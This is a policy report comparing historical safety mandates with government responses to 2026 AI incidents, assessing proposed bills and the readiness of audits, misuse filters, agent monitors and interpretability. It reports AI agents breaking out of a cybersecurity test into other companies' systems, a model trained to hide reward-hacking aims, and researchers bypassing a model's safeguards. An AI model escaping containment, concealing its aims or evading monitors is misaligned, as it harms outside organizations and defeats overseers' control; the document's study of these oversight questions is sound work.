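| TCAS | Pilots' reports and monitoring of alerts | Standard logic that all units share | Decades, but with software updates | FAA, and other regulators abroad | Software revised, system kept |
| TPWS | Counts of signals passed at danger, and rare accidents | A protection system in service | Decades | The government | Kept |
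| Double hulls | Rare accidents | A form of construction | 25 to 30 years | Congress | Kept |
| Early locator transmitters | False alarms, and failures after crashes | Approval against a weak specification | Until the unit wears out | FAA, with limits set by Congress | Old units still legal |

The history of TCAS gives some evidence that faults are corrected sooner when they appear often. Needless alerts annoyed pilots and controllers every day, and engineers reduced them within three years of the system's entry into full-time service. The fault that contributed to the Überlingen collision appeared only in rare encounters, and Europe took 15 years to make the correction compulsory. The two cases also differed in other ways, including the number of countries that had to agree, so the frequency of the faults may not explain the whole difference in speed.

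A performance test lets companies change their products without a new law. Carmakers were able to move from automatic belts to airbags under the 1984 rule on automatic restraints because both could pass. But a badly chosen test can still entrench a design. The crash test with an unbelted adult dummy encouraged powerful airbags until NHTSA changed it. A performance rule also does not require anyone to exceed the minimum. Britain's regulations have always allowed ETCS, but railways can comply with the more basic TPWS.

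The redesigned airbag spread without a retrofit partly because people replace their cars fairly often. NHTSA's 1997 change applied to new cars, so the older, more dangerous bags stayed on the road until owners replaced their cars. The same approach would take much longer with ships or airliners. Software can shorten the wait. Katz and colleagues note that engineers can update the logic of ACAS X by loading a new table. Regulators would still have to approve the table, but airlines would not have to replace the equipment.

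NHTSA could change its crash test within months because Congress had required airbags without specifying how hard they should inflate. The Coast Guard could only advise Congress about alternatives to the double hull, and the FAA concluded that a law passed in 2000 prevented it from requiring better locator transmitters. An agency may also choose not to change a rule when it is free to do so. The FAA kept foil flight recorders legal for about 30 years, although no statute required it to, because it usually considered better ones too expensive.

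## What did governments reach for after the AI incidents of 2026?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face had announced the breach the week before and blamed an autonomous AI agent. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model the company had not yet released. By September, several companies had disclosed that models had entered real outside systems during similar tests.

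The harm disclosed was unauthorized access to other organizations' computers, not deaths or injuries. That made the incidents closer to the Air Canada near miss at San Francisco, or to Waymo's drives into closed freeway lanes, than to the fatal crashes at Cerritos and Ladbroke Grove. Even so, the incidents became a standard argument for new AI laws within days.

### Laws already in force

Some legal duties existed before the disclosures. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as filling a void Congress had left. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

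These laws may not adequately cover a break-in that injures nobody. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, before an event counts as a critical safety incident, while a federal draft from June 2026 did not.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty depends on one definition whose scope is unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI recommends interpreting the existing duty more broadly and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily.

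### The American responses

As of early December, Congress had passed none of the federal bills that followed the disclosures. The table lists the main responses by date.

| Date in 2026 | Response | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act | The ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model, and incident reports | Proposed |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and outside verification | Proposed; later revised |
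| September 29 | White House order and accord with six companies | Four safety commitments in the accord, at first without dates | Accord voluntary |
| December 2 | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government testing and safety standards | Proposed |
| December 3 | MONITOR Act | Approval before a model's release | Proposed |
| December 3 | Deadlines for the accord | Outside auditors hired by December 31, among other steps | Voluntary |
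| December 7 | California bills | A temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, and emergency shutdown plans | Proposed |

Congress also received two narrower bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and a liability bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. Within 90 days, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident, as under California's law. After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown, and an appeal would not suspend the order. A company that disobeyed could owe $20 million a day, or $500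 million in 25 days.

The bill also gives the department 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. Companies could therefore face the requirement three months before the government describes a good way to meet it.

Congress made little progress on AI legislation over the summer and early fall. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

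The administration instead negotiated a voluntary accord, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that came from a later meeting between the companies and the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

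California legislators went further on December 7, introducing a package of bills to pause self-improving AI temporarily, strengthen human oversight, set safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Such a pause would resemble the grounding orders for aircraft, except that it would stop an activity because of what it might lead to, before any disaster had happened.

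### Three broader bills compared

By early December, Congress had three detailed proposals for regulating frontier models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
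| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How the government could block a model | By acting against a dangerous model | By withholding the approval required for release | By order of the commerce secretary |
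| Notable feature | No binding federal safety standards | A license for each advanced model | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The original FRONTIER Act shows in detail how such a system might work. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the strictest duties would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier with access to its unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

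A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The 787 returned to service quickly in part because Boeing and the FAA had agreed on a written test, and this requirement would push the commerce secretary toward something similar. But the bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A breach like the one at Hugging Face might have to be reported as a loss of control without justifying a stop.

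The SAFE AI Act would cover models that companies use only internally as well as those they release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, require companies to keep people meaningfully involved in developing frontier models. Hashim and colleagues believe the center could use that power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, a provision that fits the Hugging Face breach much better than a rule about deaths does.

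The bills also differ in how soon they would take effect. The July version of FRONTIER gave the Commerce Department 180 days to write its three main sets of rules. Under SAFE AI, the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most duties would begin only after 18 months. If Congress passed SAFE AI on January 1, 2027, those duties would start in July 2028, almost two years after OpenAI's disclosure. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. The history of positive train control suggests that a shorter deadline would not help unless the regulator could hire and train its evaluators in time.

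### What existed before July 21

Sponsors of these bills often cite the incidents. Jacobs mentioned models that "hack other companies' systems" when she and her colleagues released an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). But legislators had drafted many of the main provisions before the incidents.

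The Kill Switch bill is the clearest example. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to two recent events, including the OpenAI breach. But the bill's text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

The bill's wording also suggests that its drafters had a different kind of accident in mind. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and OpenAI's models broke out during an internal evaluation. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the breakout doesn't count, though the government could answer that the test was no longer controlled once the agent reached another company's computers. The bill also applies to technology that a company makes available to others, but one of the models was unreleased.

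The other event Lieu's office cited does fit the dates. In June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The order restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The government had in effect shut down two models using a law written for another purpose, and the Kill Switch bill would give it a law better suited to doing so.

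The FRONTIER Act is older still, because it began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte released on June 4. That draft already contained safety frameworks, incident reports and licensed verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) confirms that the July bill came out of that work. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but they had spent the previous seven weeks revising the draft.

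An announcement rather than an accident seems to have prompted the June draft. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April. Trahan said the announcement had moved her to back the draft. Birkland counts events that reveal the possibility of greater future harm as potential focusing events, so the announcement may qualify. A demonstration of what an AI model can do may attract political attention before the model has harmed anyone.

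Government review of new models also predated the incidents. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that President Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews shortly before June 4. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By July 8 the administration had cleared a broad release, which the Center for American Progress described as formalizing government approval of frontier models. An earlier bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have required advanced systems to pass safety tests in a program led by the Department of Energy before companies could sell them, according to Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*.

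The disclosures may have had more influence on how strict the later bills were. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. By July the sponsors had narrowed the ban to the risks the federal bill covered, partly to answer critics such as the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to Capitol Releases. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE AI the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development and with AI that improves itself. They consider SAFE AI and MONITOR the strongest proposals so far.

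The effect of the incidents is hard to separate from other pressures in the same months. Beyer cited both "recent AI incidents" and warnings from experts. In September, Schiff (2026) described a week of such warnings in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He praised the suggestion of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and added that the biggest companies were themselves asking for regulation.

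So far the evidence fits Kingdon's account, in which advocates attach existing proposals to a new problem. It gives weaker support to the claim that governments respond to disasters by mandating whatever technology is ready. A bill can be ready before the device it requires, as happened with positive train control, and nobody yet knows which of these bills, if any, will pass. In the seven earlier cases that involved a disaster, the median time to a requirement was 17 months. At that pace, a federal AI mandate would come in December 2027.

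### Capabilities and procedures

Most of the proposals require companies to follow procedures rather than to install a particular safeguard. FRONTIER relies on written frameworks, reports and audits, and MONITOR relies on licenses. SAFE AI would leave its safety standards to the regulator. The voluntary accord mentions technical controls, but the companies will write the standards for those controls.

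The Kill Switch bill is the main exception, because it specifies what a company must be technically able to do. Anthropic already used at least part of that ability in June, when it cut off every user of two models. Stopping a model that has copied itself to someone else's computers would be much harder.

Procedures can also be unready if too few people are qualified to carry them out. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), states that no independent private market for checking AI developers exists yet. It recommends that the government do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms. SAFE AI is closest to this approach, while FRONTIER and MONITOR depend on private verifiers from the start. The original FRONTIER bill would at least have required the Government Accountability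 Office to report every year on the verifiers and their independence from the industry.

Under the accord, six companies are asked to hire outside auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract, much as aircraft owners in the 1970s could comply by buying a transmitter that might not work in a crash.

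## Which AI safety measures could be required today?

An AI company can promise to hire an outside auditor, but no device exists that guarantees a model has the aims its developer intended. Most AI safety measures fall between these two in feasibility.

The readiness scale fits AI less well than it fits aircraft equipment, which an authority certifies before airlines use it. AI companies often put a safeguard into daily use before anyone outside the company has tested it, and no authority certifies such products. The table therefore shows the furthest step each measure has reached in practice and, separately, whether it has a written specification.

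| Measure | Furthest step reached | Written specification | Who could supply it | How to measure success | Best-documented weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Routine service | Yes, in state and EU law | Developers | Share of serious incidents reported on time | Definitions omit break-ins that injure nobody |
| Activity logs | Routine service | No common one for AI agents | Developers, cloud companies | Whether investigators can reconstruct events | Explain harm but do not prevent it |
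| Security of model weights | Routine service, but not against the most capable governments | Partial | Developers, security firms | Attempted break-ins by hired testers | No proven defense against the best-funded attackers |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Routine service | Partial, and soon out of date | Developers, outside evaluators, governments | Whether results predict what models do in use | Models outgrow the tests |
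| Outside audits | Routine service at the lowest level; an idea at the highest | Proposed levels, no binding standard | A few nonprofits and firms | Errors found that the company had missed or hidden | The company controls the evidence |
| Misuse filters | Routine service for current models; prototype for stronger ones | Companies' own standards | Developers | Attacks blocked and harmless requests refused | A stronger model needs a better filter |
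| Shutdown capability | Routine service on a developer's own computers; an idea for copies elsewhere | No | Developers, cloud companies | Time taken in a drill | Cannot reach copies outside the developer's control |
| Monitoring of agents | Routine service at some developers | No | Developers | Share of planted bad actions detected | Depends partly on models' reasoning staying readable |
| Interpretability | Working prototype | No | A few research groups | Whether it finds an aim that researchers planted | Explains only part of what a model does |
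| Training for trustworthy aims | Routine service for shaping behavior; prototype at most for assuring aims | Published principles, but no test of aims | Developers | Behavior in tests | Good behavior does not prove good aims |

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, it focuses largely on public reporting and requires large developers to publish a safety framework every year. The framework describes how the developer identifies and reduces major risks, but the developer chooses the methods.

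*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore makes companies disclose evidence now so that later rules can be better. AEI also considers mandatory transparency the right start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

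New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state opened its registration website in November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's law also takes effect in 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through simulated attacks, to maintain adequate cybersecurity and to report serious incidents. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives companies a detailed way to comply.

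| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Computing used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
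| Testing | As the company's framework describes | As the company's framework describes | Required by the Act; the code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions |

Incident reporting is the most developed measure in the table, but the state laws' requirement of actual harm excludes some incidents. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to OpenAI's breach. Legislators could fix this by changing a few sentences. Outside researchers may also learn little from the reports, because California exempts them from its public records law, and New York does too, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

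### Logs, locked weights and off switches

An activity log records the instructions an AI agent received, the programs it ran and the computers it contacted. Ordinary business software already keeps such records, so a mandate would mainly have to specify what to store, how long to keep it and who may read it. Like a flight recorder, a log helps only if nobody erases the relevant part before investigators request it. Logs can also contain users' private conversations, so a mandate would probably cause a privacy dispute like the one pilots began in 1960.

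Weights are the numbers that training produces. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters, monitors or off switch. Companies protect them with familiar methods, such as limiting who has access and watching for large transfers of data. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights*, and judged that no company could yet reach the highest, which would prevent theft by the most capable governments. The problem was still unsolved in late 2026, when Anthropic cited the need to secure its weights better as one reason to delay training its next model.

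A developer can easily shut down a model on its own computers, as Anthropic showed when it suspended two models in June. Governments could require shutdown drills and time them. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed that companies maintain verified shutdown procedures and that the state be able to order their use in an emergency. New York's governor has also said her state could require a "kill switch," according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). But once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

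### Tests that models outgrow

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could help someone do serious harm. Testers may ask it to break into a practice network, or compare its advice on dangerous biology with an expert's. Under a policy like Anthropic's, a model that crosses a set threshold must have stronger safeguards. A developer may also slow a release when tests are inconclusive. OpenAI did so with its Astra model in August 2026 because the company could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

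The best-known general measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The calculation fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 77 percent of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 54-hour horizon would complete 87 percent. On one-hour tasks, the scores would be 96 and 98 percent. Doubling the horizon would then raise the one-hour score by only two points, which a small test could easily miss.

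METR has had to keep replacing its tasks for this reason. The tasks behind its original estimate mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A new set of tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied increase over a year from tenfold to 17-fold.

Early in 2026, a METR researcher predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create software tasks long enough to measure agents through the end of the year. They did create harder tasks, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. But the paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting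 harder to measure." If horizons keep doubling at that pace, a test with room for a tenfold improvement would stay useful for about a year, and its longest tasks would take a person nearly seven working weeks.

Tests of many important abilities also have no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such test, in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the results useful. That is mildly reassuring about how far models can automate research, but it also means people still have to write and grade the hardest tests.

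Developers have the same problem with their internal tests. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in August that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities."

A government could require capability tests today, but a law that named particular tests would soon be out of date. Under the SAFE AI bill, most duties would begin after 18 months. At the current pace, the time horizon would double five times in that period, becoming 32 times as long. It would be safer for a law to name the dangers to test for and let a regulator replace the tests. NHTSA had that power over its crash tests and used it to make airbags safer within months.

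### What an auditor can see

A capability test examines a model, while an audit also examines the company that developed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with secure access to information the public cannot see. An auditor might check how the company uses a model internally, how it protects the weights, and who can overrule a safety decision.

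Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and recommend the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess one system. The second requires more confidential information and a view of the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judge that the third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. A law that required an audit without naming a level could therefore produce anything from a review of documents to a thorough investigation.

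METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what good access looks like in practice. The evaluators studied internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made such cuts. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence.

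Investors also trust financial auditors without seeing all the records, but those auditors follow common standards and answer to a regulator. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors. California began building part of this in 2026, when it passed laws to create a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organizations. A California Assembly analysis of the plan describes a commission that would set minimum and advanced standards and could suspend an auditor's registration.

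Audits also go out of date. A developer may change a model, its software or its safeguards at any time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend automatic monitoring between full audits, with new reviews after a major release or serious incident. Anthropic has tried another solution by giving evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" inside the company, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Evaluators inside the company can notice changes sooner than visiting ones, but they may find it harder to stay independent of the people they work with.

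### Filters good enough for last year's model

A misuse filter, or classifier, is a separate program that checks a user's requests and the model's replies and blocks dangerous ones. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described an influential version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote rules about which chemical, biological and similar content to allow, had a model generate examples, and trained the filters on those examples. In an automated test with 10,000 attacks, 86 percent succeeded against a model without the filters and 4.4 percent against one with them. The filters refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and increased computation by about 24 percent.

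Because dangerous requests are rare, even a filter with those low error rates can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are dangerous. The filter would stop about 9.6 of them and wrongly block 3,800 harmless ones, or about 400 for each dangerous request it stopped. Making the filter stricter would catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests from chemists, doctors and security researchers.

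In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters of this type. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company's chief scientist had said the model was better than earlier ones, in internal tests, at advising novices on making biological weapons. Anthropic's written standard required protection against "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company had to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone build such a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. This is a loose performance standard because it sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed. The company expected people to find new weaknesses.

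Misuse filters were already in routine use when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters. He wrote that the filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson).

A simple calculation shows how readiness can decline even if a filter works as well as before:

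expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × harm from each success

If each successful attack on a new model does ten times as much harm, the filter has to let through a tenth as many attacks to keep the expected harm the same. A 4.4 percent failure rate would have to fall to 0.44 percent. Similarly, brakes that suit a light train may be inadequate for a heavy one.

Requests for hacking help are harder to filter than requests for weapons advice, because someone repairing a system often asks the same questions as someone attacking it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it initially gave the model only to selected organizations for defensive work. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the company planned to refine the safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing models like Mythos widely. A regulator could require the same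 sequence, much as the Office of Technology Assessment wanted some airliners to fly with TCAS before the rest of the fleet.

### Watching agents at work

Agents act over hours or days, so a filter on single messages can miss a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps. Developers therefore use other programs, called monitors, to review an agent's actions and alert a person or stop the agent. They can test a monitor by planting bad actions among ordinary ones and counting how many of the planted ones it catches. As with misuse filters, too many false alarms would lead people to ignore the monitor.

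Some monitors also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues from several companies and institutes called this a promising but fragile opportunity. It is fragile because new training methods could make the reasoning less readable, so this measure, too, could become less ready to require as models change.

### The companies' own pauses

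The release pause was one of several steps that Anthropic announced on November 30. Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei attributed the delay to weight security and alignment (making a model's aims match its developer's intentions) and said no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from building more capable models to alignment and related projects. The company had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring and controls. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better ones.

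These steps resemble grounding orders that a company imposes on itself, but the conditions for ending them are vague. The FAA had a written test plan with pass criteria for the 787, whereas Anthropic decides for itself when its filters and security are good enough.

The significance of the six-week training delay is also disputed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an AI Futures Project forecast that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both can be right, since a delay may greatly reduce one company's lead without slowing its competitors.

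### Looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to find out why a model behaves as it does, whereas filters and monitors check only the behavior itself. The researchers look for patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to ideas a person would recognize. They can then change a pattern and check whether the model's answer changes as they predicted.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found activity representing Texas before it answered Austin. When they replaced that activity with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. In another experiment, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit at the same time. But when they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. A regulator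 therefore cannot rely on a model's own account of its reasons.

Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also explains one answer at a time, but a regulator would want to know how a model will behave across millions of situations.

Marks and colleagues came closer to a practical test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that aim. Four teams tried to discover the aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, using interpretability, searches of the data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team, which could only question the model, failed.

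The training data contained strong clues, so the experiment supports giving auditors deep access at least as much as it supports interpretability. The organizers also knew what they had hidden, so they could tell when a team was right. When an aim arises by accident, nobody has a known answer to check the findings against. Interpretability is therefore a working prototype. A law could fund it or require companies to give researchers access, but could not yet specify an interpretability test that a model must pass.

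### Training a model to have good aims

Every major developer already trains its models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and act on published principles. People or other AI systems rate a model's responses, and training makes the better-rated behavior more likely. This works well enough to make models useful. But a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can get the same ratings as one that has the intended aims.

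The break-ins of 2026 showed the limits of this training. Axios reported that Anthropic, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low." A law could require a company to use a particular training method, but inspectors could not confirm that the method had produced the right aims.

### What governments would probably require

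After a major incident, the most likely requirements are broader incident reporting, outside audits, tests before release and the ability to shut a model down. The Governor of California's November proposals include all four, along with a power to limit AI that designs its own successors. The industry's proposals overlap with these. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, resident evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and the pace of development. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei would also let the government block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities.

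Most of these measures are procedures, and governments could require basic versions soon. They would help officials learn what happened, delay a dangerous release and stop a model running on computers they know about. None of them can establish that the next model has the aims its developer intended. Containment may still be worth requiring, as it was for the 787's batteries. The steel box around those batteries held the fire whatever had started it, but an AI agent may be able to look for a way out of its containment.

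Some experts think current methods, properly applied, are enough. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society can control AI largely with established tools, such as limited permissions, monitoring, fail-safes and audits. They expect people to adopt AI slowly enough in risky settings to correct mistakes, and they doubt that safety efforts should concentrate on the model itself. The record so far gives this view some support, because the break-ins disclosed in the summer of 2026 caused no known deaths. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate for what is coming, but accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems other than their economic and social effects.

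Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small," but one of his conditions is "how well we can look inside" a model, and researchers can so far do this only partly. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, and does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

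It is reasonable to argue that existing methods are enough for current models. The argument is much weaker for future models, because it depends on knowing what the next models can do and on filters keeping up with them. In 2026 METR reported that it was getting harder to know what new models can do, and Anthropic held back new models because of concerns about whether filters could keep up.

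## How much does it matter whether safety methods arrive before the incident?

Suppose researchers finish an AI safety method a year before someone else would have found it. By the simplest accounting, their work adds one year of use. It may add much more if a serious incident happens during that year, because a government could then write the method into a law that lasts for decades. If the method had arrived a year later, the government might already have required something worse.

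Hendrycks and Mazeika made an early version of this argument in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They quoted Friedman's line about the ideas that are lying around and advised researchers to prepare tools before a crisis. Their example was anomaly detection, which alerts people when a model behaves unusually or meets an unfamiliar situation. They wrote that because researchers had started on it early, it might be "simple and reliable enough for inclusion in regulation" by the time of a crisis.

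"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argues that safety features cost less if engineers include them from the start, and cites an estimate that about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. That figure is from a 1984 report on buying military aircraft, so it may not apply to AI models, which developers revise far more often than aircraft.

### A simple model

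Assume that incidents serious enough to produce a law happen at random, at an average rate of r per year, and that a method will be ready in T years. The chance that it is ready before the first incident is:

chance of being in time = e^(−rT)

If r is 0.3, or about one incident every three years, a method that is three years away has a 41 percent chance of being in time. Finishing it in two years raises the chance to 55 percent. The value of that head start also depends on what the government does next:

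value = rise in the chance of being in time × chance that the government chooses the method × its advantage over the fallback × years the rule lasts

The fallback is whatever the government would require instead of the safety method. The inputs in the table are invented because nobody has good data on any of them. In the base case, the government has a 25 percent chance of choosing the method if it is ready, the method prevents 100 more deaths a year than the fallback, and the rule lasts 10 years. Each row changes one input.

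| Case | Rise in the chance of being in time | Effect of finishing in two years instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 14 points | 36 deaths prevented |
| One incident every 10 years | 8 points | 19 deaths prevented |
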